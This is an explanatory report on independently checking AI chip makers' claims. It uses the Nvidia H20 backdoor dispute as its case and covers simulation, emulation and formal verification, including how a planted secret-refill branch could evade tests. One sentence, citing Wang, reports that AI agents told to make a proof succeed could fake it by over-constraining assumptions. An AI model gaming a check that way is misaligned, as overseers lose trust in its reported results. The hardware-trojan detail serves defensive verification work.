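# Independent technical verification of AI chips: checking claims about behaviour, security and safety

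## What claims are made about AI chips, and who needs them checked?

AI chips are the processors that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, which carry out very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Independent technical verification means that someone other than a chip's maker checks what the maker says about it, for instance that it stays under a speed limit or has no secret functions. The claimant is the party that makes the claim, usually the company that designed the chip, and the verifier is the outside party that checks it. A chip exists as a set of computer files long before it is manufactured, so a verifier can do much of the work with electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design, simulate and check chips and prepare them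 for manufacture.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had developed for sale in China within American export limits. Washington had blocked those sales in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and to submit supporting materials, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a system without its owner's agreement. The notice cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, and mentioned calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips,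 but it contained no technical finding.

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". Tang (2025) also reported this statement in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. Five days later, in the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company attributed the security of its products to "rigorous internal testing, independent validation and full compliance with global cybersecurity standards". The post did not name a laboratory or include any test results.

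After the denial, a commentary in the state-run People's Daily still asked for "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that by 12 August the authorities had urged Chinese firms to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Later that month Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said he hoped the company's response to Beijing would "be sufficient", Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. In 2023 the same regulator had failed the American memory-chip maker Micron in a formal security review, and some Chinese infrastructure operators then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, according to Geopolitechs.

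The accusation would have been easier to prove than the denial, because it would have been enough for one H20 to shut down on a secret command in front of witnesses. No single demonstration could prove the denial, which covers everything the chip might ever do.

Yuyuantiantan, an account with links to Chinese state media, described specific forms a backdoor could take in *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), but offered no evidence that the H20 contained one. An extra circuit in the power-management module might cut the chip's power after 500 hours of use, or at a preset temperature or voltage. The start-up code might check the chip's location or licence and block start-up. A routine driver update might carry an activation command.

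A regulator could rule out the 500-hour timer by running a crate of H20s for 600 hours, but this would not reveal a timer that fires at 5,000 hours, or one that fires at 500 hours only at an unusual voltage. Monitoring the network would not reveal a timer either, since a timer needs no message from outside, but it would help with remote commands. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that advanced chips have no network connection of their own. A remote command therefore has to pass through the host computer, where the owner can look for it. Nvidia could have opened its design files, and a reviewer could have searched them for any counter with a path to the power controls, but the reviewer would still have had to trust that the chips in the crate were made from those files.

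Nvidia's first statement was about remote access and control, so it would have been literally true of a chip that a built-in timer could disable. Its later promise that its chips have no kill switches seems to close that gap, though the company did not define "kill switch".

### From specification to working chip

Where a hidden timer could be inserted, and who could insert it, depends on how chips are made. The industry has no standard list of stages. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists eight, from concept to end of life. It is more useful for a verifier to follow the form that the design takes, because that is what a verifier can examine.

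A chip begins as a **specification**, a document that sets out what the chip should do. The claimant writes it, often with large customers. The typical fault at this stage is that the document lists the functions the chip must have but leaves out what it must never do.

Designers then write the **RTL** (register-transfer level), the chip's source code, which specifies how its stored values change at each tick of the clock. But much of a modern chip consists of IP cores, ready-made circuit blocks that the claimant licenses from other companies. Jason Oberg of the hardware-security company Cycuity complains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* (about 2022) that buyers get little information about the security of these blocks. A claimant can therefore make a false claim about its chip in good faith, because it knows too little about the parts it licensed.

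EDA tools turn the RTL into a **netlist**, the list of logic gates and the wires between them. The claimant runs the tools, but another company usually wrote them. A bug or malicious change introduced at this step does not appear in the RTL. Engineers then use tools to turn the netlist into the **layout**, the geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. The claimant sends the layout file to a factory.

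Most chip companies own no factory, so the claimant usually sends the layout to another company for manufacture. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS. The factory or a specialist supplier makes the **masks**, plates that carry the pattern of each layer, and a changed mask changes every chip printed from it. The factory then prints many copies of the chip onto a **wafer**, a disc of silicon. At this stage someone could add circuitry or alter the process, and every factory also produces ordinary defects.

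In the next stage, **packaging**, contractors or the factory cut the wafer up, mount each chip with its memory, test it, and load secret keys into it. Someone who copies those keys can later impersonate the chip, and a corrupt or careless tester can pass chips that should have failed. The chip should also switch at this stage from what Oberg describes as a manufacturing mode, "where everything is open", to a production mode that locks things down, sometimes by burning tiny fuses. Anyone who finds a way back into the manufacturing mode has a backdoor, even if nobody planted one.

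The last stage is **firmware**, the low-level software that controls the chip. This is the only stage that never really finishes, because the claimant writes the firmware and can replace it years after the sale.

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. Rekhi and colleagues argue that an attacker can add a trojan circuit only before packaging, and they rank who is best placed to do it. They score the threat at 10 when a designer, an integrator (who combines the blocks) and a manufacturer all work together. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They state that the scores show only the order of the threats, not how much worse one is than another. Their reason for the order is persuasive: a good trojan activates only on some very rare combination of inputs, and the designer knows which combinations are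 rare.

Chip buyers are therefore usually asked to trust the party best able to hide something. John Hallman of Siemens EDA told Semiconductor Engineering that there were no openly documented cases of a maliciously implanted hardware backdoor, but that academic work had shown it to be "very possible". He also thought the hardware world was much more tight-lipped than the software world, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence either way.

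### Five kinds of claim

"No backdoors" is one sort of claim among several, and different people lose out when each turns out to be false.

The simplest claims concern *function and performance*. Since January 2026 the United States has considered exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, provided they stay below two limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets these at a total processing performance of 21,000 (a score that combines the speed of a chip's arithmetic with the length of the numbers it works on) and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporting state needs these figures checked, so before each shipment an independent laboratory must confirm them on samples it picks. The rule requires the laboratory to confirm "technical capabilities and functions" and names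 four figures, all about processing speed, data rates or memory size. In its press release, however, the Bureau said the testing would verify "performance and security", which could easily lead readers to believe that the laboratory also looks for backdoors.

Claims about the *absence of hidden functions* are the H20 kind. The buyer needs them checked, or the buyer's government.

*Resistance to attack* matters most to people who run valuable models or process private data on someone else's machines. On AI chips, the main example is confidential computing, a set of features meant to hide data and code from whoever operates the machine. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), with Nvidia's Blackwell chips the hardware encrypts the customer's share of the main computer's memory using keys that the operator's software never holds. It also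 encrypts the connections between the processor and GPUs, and between GPUs.

All of this depends on a root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds secret keys and that the other security features rely on. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works on Nvidia's older H100. A small processor starts early and checks Nvidia's digital signature on the main firmware before letting it run. The manufacturer burns a unique identity key into fuses in each chip, and only a separate engine can access it. The chip uses a second key, derived from identities of this sort, to sign a report on its own state, including which software it is running. Engineers call this remote attestation. The GPU releases the keys for the session only after the customer's side has checked the report.

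Nvidia's attestation report shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running genuine Nvidia firmware. This is very useful to a customer who trusts Nvidia but distrusts the cloud company. It doesn't help a regulator who suspects Nvidia, because Nvidia signs the firmware and designed the circuit that writes the report. It is also hard to examine how the report is produced. Gu and colleagues found that some of the engines involved appear in Nvidia's public documents only in diagrams, and that Nvidia attributes attestation to one engine in a company talk and to another in its patents.

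Claims of *safe failure* come from a different engineering tradition. In its blog post denying any backdoors, NVIDIA lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the uses of its GPUs. A carmaker needs to know that if a stray particle flips a bit during a calculation, the chip will correct the error or raise an alarm before the car acts on the result. Security features do not provide this assurance. NVIDIA does not even promise that a system using its confidential computing will stay available.

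The last kind of claim is *enforcement of a rule*, meaning that the chip will not run without a current licence, outside a permitted country, or in too large a cluster. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2025, would have required location checks on exported AI chips. Whoever wrote the rule needs this claim checked, and the chip's owner has a reason to get around the rule. This claim is close to the opposite of the one in the H20 dispute. An American official might want proof that a chip has a licence lock and a location check, but Yuyuantiantan lists both as grounds for refusing to buy. A single chip could not satisfy both sides unless they agreed on exactly which controls it contains and who can use them.

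### Turning a claim into something checkable

No tool can check these claims as stated. A verifier needs a property, which is a statement about the design precise enough for a tool to test or prove. The verifier also needs to know the adversary, meaning who might try to make the statement false and with what powers. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) summarises a NIST meeting where Lok Yan of DARPA, the US defence research agency, made the same point about security metrics. Yan said that such metrics mean something only once people have identified the assets, the use and the threats. Defining threats takes work even inside one company. Matthew Areno of Intel told the meeting that Intel's teams had each modelled threats in their own way and had trouble exchanging the results.

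The rewordings below are illustrations, and an engineer would tighten them further.

| The claim as people make it | A property that someone could check | Who or what might break it |
|---|---|---|
| "It is under the export limit." | No program, at any setting the chip accepts, reaches a processing performance of 21,000 or a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s. | A buyer who re-enables circuits that the maker had switched off |
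| "It has no kill switch." | No counter, sensor reading or incoming message can cut power to the core, apart from a published list of protective shutdowns. | The designer, who knows every line of the RTL |
| "Your data are private." | Someone who controls the host's operating system and the link to the GPU cannot read the customer's data. | A cloud operator with full access to the machine, short of opening the chip |
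| "It fails safely." | Any single flipped bit in a named set of circuits triggers an alarm within a fixed number of clock ticks. | Radiation, heat and age |
| "Nobody can bypass the usage limit." | Without a valid signed licence the chip stops after a set number of hours, even if someone cuts the power, resets the clock or reinstalls old firmware. | The owner, who has the chip in hand and years to work on it |

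The kill-switch row needs its exception because processors commonly, and rightly, shut themselves down when they overheat. A flat statement that nothing can cut the power would therefore be false of many legitimate chips. But a circuit that cuts the power at a preset temperature is also one of the backdoors that Yuyuantiantan imagines. The legitimate circuit differs from the backdoor in that its maker has published the threshold and the threshold makes engineering sense. No tool can make that judgment, so people have to agree on a list of acceptable shutdown conditions before a tool can look for anything that is not on it.

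Naming the adversary also shows which attacks a claim leaves out. Nvidia's confidential computing is designed for a powerful attacker, according to Gu and colleagues, one who may control the host's operating system, tamper with traffic between processor and GPU, load other firmware onto the GPU or remove it from the machine. It does not promise protection against denial of service or sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. A bank that rents GPUs from a large cloud company can probably tolerate those exclusions. But for a government that wants a usage limit to hold in a rival's data centre, excluding physical attacks removes most of the value, since the rival can open as many packages as it likes.

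### Three questions about any property

A verifier who has specified a property and an adversary must still answer three separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

**Does the design have the property?** A verifier with access to the design files (the RTL or netlist) can check this using simulation, which runs a software model of the design on chosen inputs, or emulation, which runs the design much faster on special reprogrammable hardware. Formal verification either proves mathematically that the property holds for all inputs or finds a counterexample. For the H20, a verifier would look for the timer in the design files.

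**Is the manufactured chip that design?** The design files can answer part of this question. Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit, such as the RTL and the netlist, behave the same. After the layout goes to the factory, the evidence has to come from masks, wafers and finished chips, and is harder to get. Some claims can be checked without matching the chip to its design files. For example, an export laboratory can measure the speed of real chips without knowing which files they came from, although it learns only about the samples it measured and the programs it ran. Checking a claim that something is absent from a chip does require that match.

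**Does the chip keep the property in use?** A chip can lose a property because its owner attacks it, its circuits age, someone finds a way back into a factory mode or, most importantly, its firmware changes. The H100's driver loads firmware onto the chip at startup, and the chip will run any main firmware with a valid Nvidia signature. If the H20 works the same way, a Chinese regulator who had checked every line of its RTL and compared the silicon with the layout would still have had to examine the next firmware update.

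## What can simulation show about how a chip behaves?

A chip company that finds a mistake in the RTL during simulation may be able to fix it in an afternoon, whereas fixing it after the chip is made may require a new set of masks. A verifier can use the same simulator to check a claim. For example, to check that a chip stops when its licence runs out, the verifier lets the simulated licence run out and sees whether the simulated chip stops.

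### How a simulation run works

The engineer starts with a model of the design, usually the RTL itself. The simulator tracks every stored value in that design and, at each clock tick, computes the next values from the RTL.

Engineers write a testbench, a program that feeds test inputs to the design and collects its outputs. They choose some inputs by hand to test a particular case, such as a licence message with a forged signature. The computer picks others at random, within rules that keep them legal, because nobody can think of every case.

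The testbench also needs the expected results. For arithmetic, engineers often write a second, simpler version of the circuit in an ordinary programming language, called a golden model, and compare the two outputs bit by bit. For a security rule, the check may be a single line stating, for example, that the licence counter never goes up unless a valid message has just arrived. Without that line, the simulator will not report a violation even if one occurs during the run.

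Engineers then measure coverage, meaning how much of the design the tests exercised. Line coverage is the share of RTL lines that ran at least once, and toggle coverage is the share of signals that switched between 0 and 1. Engineers also list situations that worry them, such as a message arriving when a buffer is full, and count how many occurred during the tests.

Coverage is good at showing which parts of a design the tests have not exercised. It does not measure whether the tests check the results, so an engineer could delete every check from a testbench without lowering the design's line coverage. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about security tests in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*. To catch a fault, a test needs both an input that triggers it and a check that rejects the resulting behaviour. A verifier who receives a claimant's coverage report should therefore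 ask for the checks as well.

### Simulators, emulators and prototypes

A chip running at 200 megahertz goes through 200 million clock cycles each second, as Electronic Design's *Hardware Emulation* points out. DeepChip, a website for chip designers, reported in 2013 that software simulation of a 100-million-gate design ran at under one cycle per second, so simulating one second of the chip's operation would take more than six years. Even moderately sized designs may run at only hundreds of cycles per second in simulation, according to Tech Design Forum's *Why emulation performance doesn’t matter (on its own)*. Large designs are slow to simulate because they overflow the computer's fast memory. Adding computers helps little when the test is software running on the chip, because each instruction has to wait for the one before.

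An emulator is a large, purpose-built machine. A prototype does a similar job on a few boards of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can rewire after purchase. EE Times' *Emulation vs. Prototyping* gives typical speeds of 500 kilohertz to 1 megahertz for emulators and 10 to 50 megahertz for prototypes. But a prototype can take weeks to build, and engineers can see much less of what happens inside it. The table uses wider ranges and the prices per gate from a second comparison by DeepChip (2013), and the times are calculated by division.

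| Method | Cycles per second | Price per gate in 2013 | Time to run one second of a 200 MHz chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation, 100 million gates | Under 1 | Not listed (runs on ordinary computers) | More than six years |
| Emulator | 100,000 to 2 million | 2 to 5 cents | 100 seconds to 33 minutes |
| FPGA prototype | 500,000 to 20 million | 0.25 to 1 cent | 10 seconds to 7 minutes |

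These figures are old, and the prices in particular will have changed. At 2013 prices, an emulator big enough for a billion-gate design would have cost $20 million to $50 million. A chip company can spread that cost over several products, but a small certification laboratory probably can't, and would have to rent time on an emulator or use the claimant's.

Verifying AI chips takes a lot of time on this equipment. Schirrmeister and De Schutter (2025), in *Verification in the AI Era*, write that the industry now needs "quadrillions" of verification cycles. They work for Synopsys, which sells emulators, but their reasons are sensible. An AI chip has to work with large and fast-changing software, and companies increasingly assemble it from several pieces of silicon, possibly from different suppliers. The standards for the links between chips also change quickly. A quadrillion cycles would take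 a one-megahertz emulator about 32 years, so companies split the work between many machines.

*A Bumblebee Moment for AI Silicon* (Stahl, 2026), also from Synopsys, describes one such effort by the startup Etched, which was developing Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers, the type of model behind most AI chatbots. Etched emulated the complete chip using 16 Synopsys emulators and 48 servers, and ran a language model with eight billion parameters through a million tokens (the word fragments that such models process). It compared the results with a golden model written in C and required every bit to match. Engineers ran small tests of single components every day, medium-sized tests of several components together, and the full language model less often.

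Stahl writes that Etched verified every computation, without sampling. This can only mean every computation in that workload, which is a tiny part of what the chip could run. The comparison was also with Etched's own golden model, so it would not have revealed a mistake that the chip and the model shared.

Stahl's warning about interfaces matters more to an outside verifier. An emulated chip needs emulated memory and links around it, and Etched found three ways to get these wrong. A model with no delay hides congestion, a model with a fixed delay misses what happens when many requests compete, and an over-optimistic model leads programmers to tune their software for a machine that will never exist. Chip companies worry about results that look too good, but a claimant subject to an export limit may be tempted to make the chip look worse, and could supply a slow memory model so that it appears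 to stay below the limit. The verifier should choose the memory model, or at least test it separately.

Emulation is also poorly suited to detecting behaviour triggered after a long delay. The 500-hour timer that Yuyuantiantan imagined in the H20 would take 1.8 quadrillion clock cycles to fire on a chip running at one gigahertz. The real chip would run through those cycles in three weeks, but a one-megahertz emulator would need 57 years. A verifier can shorten the wait by setting the timer to 499 hours and starting from there, but only after finding it in the RTL.

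### A licence counter with a secret refill

Suppose a chip carries a usage limit in the form of a licence counter. The counter falls by one with each unit of work, and the chip starts no new work once it reaches zero. It may rise only after a message with a valid signature from whoever issues the licences. Someone on the design team has added a line of their own:

```
if a message with a valid signature arrives:   counter = counter + amount
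else if the 64-bit input equals SECRET:        counter = full
else if the chip finishes a unit of work:      counter = counter - 1
```

This circuit also contains an unintentional error. If a unit of work already under way finishes just after the counter reaches zero, the subtraction wraps round to the largest number the counter can hold, giving the owner a full licence that nobody issued. Simulation is very good at finding such errors. A test that runs the licence down to zero with work still in progress will expose this one within a few ticks, and anyone can replay the same inputs and see the counter jump.

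Trying input values in simulation is very unlikely to uncover the secret refill, because a 64-bit input has 2^64 possible values, about 1.8 × 10^19. At a million trials a second, which is one trial per tick on a good emulator, trying them all would take about 585,000 years. A thousand emulators would still need 585 years. Random trials do slightly worse than a systematic search because they repeat values, and after 585,000 years on one emulator they would have only a 63 percent chance of having found the right one. After one year the chance is about one in 585,000.

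A claimant might use random trials to show that a fault is unlikely to be triggered by accident, but this doesn't rule out someone triggering it deliberately. If each trial sets off a fault with probability *p*, the chance that *N* trials all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*N*. After *N* clean trials, a statistician can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below roughly 3/*N*. A year of clean trials puts *p* below about one in ten trillion. The secret refill is within that bound, since its *p* is 1/2^64, but the person who planted the branch knows the value that triggers it and will not be choosing inputs at random.

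Coverage gives the verifier a better chance. As written above, the refill sits in a branch that no test enters, so a report of lines that never ran would list it. A careful attacker would fold the comparison into the first line, so that the counter rises if the signature is valid *or* the input equals SECRET. That line runs constantly, so line coverage would not reveal the change. Toggle coverage would still show that one signal, the result of the comparison, never switched to 1, but a reviewer might not notice it. Xiao and colleagues count coverage as high when tests reach 90 percent of lines and 80 percent of signals. On a design with a million signals, that leaves up to 200,000 that never switched, most of them for innocent reasons.

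Simulation can show that a fault exists, but it can show that no fault exists only if there are few enough possible cases to try them all. Formal verification can settle the question of the secret refill without trying each value.

### How much do tests miss in practice?

Chip companies have full access to their own designs and strong reasons to find faults, but they still miss many. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of respondents working on chips other than FPGAs achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* puts the 2024 figure at 14.4 percent, which was then the lowest in more than twenty years of tracking. Success was this rare in 2026 even though Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification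 Study* (2026) reports that verification took up roughly half of project time across the survey's 604 participants and that most projects were running late.

The survey doesn't establish why the figure fell, and its lead researcher, Harry Foster, warns against single explanations. Some of the fall may be due to a change in who answered, since more participants than before worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to get right. Respondents blamed the failures on firmware, power and timing as well as mistakes in the logic, all faults that nobody was trying to hide. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* adds that even when coverage is complete and software starts up correctly in emulation, the product can still fail because of how its parts interact.

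Xiao and colleagues planted security faults in chip designs to measure how many a set of tests would catch. Their benchmark, SecTB-RTL, has 31 small design tasks with four faults in each, 124 in all. Typical faults are a missing authorisation check or a debugging feature that leaks data. The researchers confirmed in advance that each fault was visible at the design's outputs for at least one legal input, so it was possible to catch every fault.

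They first ran a test generator that used no AI and followed a fixed template. With a limit of 32 steps per test, it caught 36 of the 124 faults. With 64 steps it caught 75, but doubling the limit again to 128 caught only three more and left 46 undetected. These detection rates should not be applied to real AI chips, because a commercial test suite runs for far longer than 128 steps and a real attacker would hide a fault much better. Even so, more of the same kind of test soon stops helping, and someone then has to think about what a particular security rule forbids.

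The researchers also tested whether AI models write better test plans when the prompt includes security information. They sent 1,860 requests, and the AI provider accepted 1,857 responses as correctly formatted. Only nine of those passed the semantic check, which tests whether a plan obeys the rules of the software that runs it. The fault was in the experiment. The software enforced a rule about reset, the signal that puts a circuit into a known starting state, but nobody had told the models about the rule. Even the researchers' own sample plan broke it. They rightly drew no conclusion about how well the models write tests.

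The episode still has a practical use, because AI-written tests are already common. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 percent of participants in the same Siemens survey used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0 percent had integrated it broadly. A claimant may soon present a verifier with a hundred thousand AI-written tests. The verifier should ask how many of them actually ran, then plant some faults in a copy of the design and count how many the tests catch. This takes little effort and, unlike coverage, measures the tests by what they find. Engineers use a closely related method, fault injection, to check claims about safe failure.

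### Models built without the RTL

Many verifiers will never see the RTL. They can still build a model of part of a chip from public documents and measurements, then compare it with real chips. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for the units that multiply matrices, or grids of numbers, which is most of the work in training or running an AI model. Nvidia calls these units tensor cores and AMD calls them matrix cores. Each computes sums of the form

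*d* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*b*ₖ + *c*

Chip makers publish little about how the units round their results, although the rounding affects the answers. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. But adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format cannot hold, so the result is rounded to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. Two chips that add in different orders can therefore give different answers even if both work correctly.

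Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out the hidden arithmetic rules of eleven Nvidia GPUs. They first used inputs that each expose one feature, such as how many bits the tensor core keeps while it adds. They wrote a software model from the results, then ran the model and the real chip on ten million random inputs at a time. They studied each mismatch, corrected the model and repeated the test until every bit matched.

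Tests on Nvidia's V100 found behaviour that would be hard to guess. When 2.25 was entered once as 1.5 × 1.5 and once as 1 × 2.25, and the same two tiny numbers were added each time, the results differed in the last bit. This happens because the chip adds the product of 1.5 × 1.5 before converting it to standard form, which leaves room for one more bit of the tiny numbers.

Other groups have used similar methods. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) modelled ten generations of Nvidia and AMD hardware and tested each instruction on more than a million sets of random inputs. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) covered three AMD generations, using ten million sets of inputs. It also corrected other researchers' finding that AMD's MI100 has three extra bits of precision, showing that the chip adds 16-bit products exactly. Anyone with the chip can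 rerun these tests, so outsiders can check one another's results.

The problem of the secret refill also applies to these models. Sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers have about 10^77 possible inputs, so ten million trials cover a negligible fraction of them. Khattak and Mikaitis argue that the circuits are simple enough for a well-chosen sample to be convincing. This is reasonable if a circuit's designers had nothing to hide, but even then sampling can miss errors. Khattak and Mikaitis had to correct their own models after a GitHub user reported a mismatch that occurred only with extremely small numbers, where the chips follow a special rule that nobody had thought to test for.

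They later measured how often such gaps show up in random tests, using a model of Nvidia's A100 that lacked both this rule and the one about 2.25. On 100,000 ordinary inputs in one 16-bit format, the model's results differed from the chip's 9.6 percent of the time. On one set of extremely small inputs they differed 0.006 percent of the time, and on another set they never differed, so a random test can miss these faults entirely, depending on how its inputs are chosen.

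Models like these can test several kinds of claim, most directly claims about *arithmetic precision*. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, can multiply 8-bit numbers and deliver the result in a 32-bit format with 23 fractional bits. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the dedicated 8-bit units keep only 13 fractional bits while adding, and Xie and colleagues also found reduced precision there. This matters to customers who train AI models in 8-bit arithmetic.

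A verifier can also test, within limits, which chip did the work. The A100 and H100 round differently, so if a seller passes off one as the other, the last bits of the results will be wrong. But in 16-bit arithmetic the L40S matches the A100 and the B200 matches the H100, so a verifier would need 8-bit tests to tell those pairs apart. A dishonest seller with a good software model of the claimed chip could also fake the results, although far more slowly than a chip produces them.

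Badash and colleagues study how to check which computation a cloud company ran. Their system repeats a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, and matched the GPU exactly in 100,000 random tests. An auditor could use it to check whether a company had quietly substituted a smaller model to save money. Without exact reproduction, the company could blame any difference on rounding. The auditor has to know which GPU the company used. The researchers have also not yet built the method into a complete AI model, which contains other operations they would have to work out first.

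Outsiders use timing models to check claims about speed. *Sim-FA* (2026) reports that Accel-Sim, an academic simulator that estimates how many cycles a GPU program will take, now covers Hopper chips. Accel-Sim depends on files describing the chip's architecture, and *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that these are often unavailable for the newest chips. The alternative is to time many small programs on a real chip and fit formulas to the results. An export laboratory could use such a model to choose the programs and settings most likely to push a chip close to its limit.

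None of these methods helps much in checking a claim that a chip lacks some function. The verifier builds the model from the chip's responses to tests, so the model leaves out any function that no test has triggered. For example, a laboratory could model the H20's arithmetic perfectly and still not know whether the chip contained a 500-hour timer.

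## What can be proved about a chip design?

Formal verification checks a design by mathematical proof instead of test runs. A tool translates the RTL into logical formulas, and an engineer writes the property to be checked in the same form. The tool then searches for a proof that the property holds or for a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that violates it. The verifier normally needs the design files, although a claimant can in principle use cryptography to prove a result without revealing them.

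### Finding the secret refill

The licence counter should rise only when someone sends a message with a valid signature. The verifier can write this as a property: *whenever the counter is higher after a clock tick than before it, a message with a valid signature arrived during that tick.* The property does not mention a secret value, so the verifier can write it without suspecting that one exists.

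Let *s*ₜ be everything the design has stored at clock cycle *t*, and *x*ₜ its inputs at that cycle. *I*(*s*₀) means *s*₀ is a state the design can be in just after a reset. *T*(*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) means the RTL turns state *s*ₜ into state *s*ₜ₊₁ when the inputs are *x*ₜ. The tool "unrolls" the design over *k* cycles by writing out *T* once for each cycle, with each copy starting from the state the previous one ended in.

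The tool then adds the negation of the property. Let *B*ₜ mean that the counter rises at tick *t* although no valid message has arrived. The complete formula is

*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *x*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (*B*₀ ∨ *B*₁ ∨ … ∨ *B*ₖ₋₁)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The tool gives this formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Any solution is a run of the design that breaks the property within *k* cycles.

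For the licence counter, checking one cycle is enough to find the flaw. The solver returns a run in which no valid message arrives, the 64-bit input equals SECRET and the counter jumps to full. It can find this input without trying all 2^64 values because the counter can jump to full without a valid message only through the second branch of the code, which requires the input to equal SECRET. That requirement fixes each of the 64 bits separately. A solver needs well under a second for a circuit this small.

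The solver returns one solution at a time. It may first return the wraparound error, in which the counter passes zero and jumps to its largest value. The engineer fixes that error and runs the solver again, repeating the process until no solutions remain.

The engineer would probably leave the circuit that checks signatures out of this formula and have the solver consider both possible results of the check, valid and invalid. This keeps the formula small, but someone then has to prove separately that the circuit accepts only valid signatures. A solver can't show that signatures are impossible to forge, because that depends on the strength of the cryptography.

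### From *k* cycles to all cycles

If the formula has no solution, the property holds for the first *k* cycles after a reset. This method, called bounded model checking, does not cover later cycles. The formula grows with every cycle checked, so *k* is often in the tens or hundreds. The 500-hour timer that Yuyuantiantan imagined would fire far later than that. A claimant can therefore truthfully report that a bounded check found nothing in a chip that contains such a timer.

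A verifier should ask for the value of *k* and whether the solver finished. Wang (2026) warns in *Between Spark and Silicon* against software that reduces every result to "success", because a bounded check is weaker than a proof and a timeout is not a pass.

To remove the bound, the engineer drops the requirement that the run begins at a reset. The solver may now start from any state *s* and has to break the property in a single tick:

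*T*(*s*, *x*, *s*′) ∧ *B*

If this has no solution, the property holds forever, because every tick begins in some state. This check also finds triggers with a long delay. Suppose the refill happens when a hidden timer reaches 500 hours. The solver can set the timer's stored value to anything, so it finds the violation by starting one tick before the deadline, even if nobody knew the timer existed.

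This method can produce false alarms, because "any state" includes states that the chip can never reach. Suppose the designers repair the wraparound error by letting a new unit of work start only if the counter is larger than the number of units already in progress. The solver can still start from an unreachable state, with the counter at zero and one unit in progress, and report that the counter wraps round.

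The engineer deals with this by adding a helping statement *J*, which in this case is that the units in progress never outnumber what is left on the counter. Induction proves *J* and the property together. First, *J* must be true after a reset, which it is, since both numbers are zero. Second, no tick that starts with *J* true may make *J* false or break the property, so the following formula must have no solution:

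*J*(*s*) ∧ *T*(*s*, *x*, *s*′) ∧ (¬*J*(*s*′) ∨ *B*)

The symbol ¬ means "not". Starting a unit keeps *J* true because of the repair, and finishing one lowers both numbers by one. A new licence raises the counter, which is harmless unless the addition overflows and leaves a small number. If the addition can overflow, the solver will find that too, and the overflow is a real error. Finding the right helping statements is often the slowest part of the work.

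Engineers also add assumptions about the inputs, such as that two messages never arrive in the same tick. Each assumption limits the inputs the solver can try. A dishonest claimant could assume that the 64-bit input only carries commands listed in the manual, and the solver would then miss the refill. Wang warns that AI agents told to make a proof succeed could similarly do so by "strengthening the environment until the counterexample becomes impossible". A verifier should check the assumptions as carefully as the property.

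### Can a secret affect an output?

A single run can violate the counter property. Secrecy is different because one run doesn't show whether an output would have changed if the secret had been different. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) gives the example of a specification that requires only that a program return an integer. A program that returns a secret integer satisfies this specification, even though it reveals the secret.

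Information-flow checks therefore compare two runs. The engineer takes two copies of the design and gives them the same public inputs but different secrets. The solver then looks for any tick at which their outputs differ. If *O*ₘ is the record of outputs over the first *m* ticks, the property is

*O*ₘ(public, secret₁) = *O*ₘ(public, secret₂)   for all public inputs, all pairs of secrets and all *m*

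This also covers timing, because the record contains the outputs at every tick. If one copy finishes a tick earlier than the other, the records differ.

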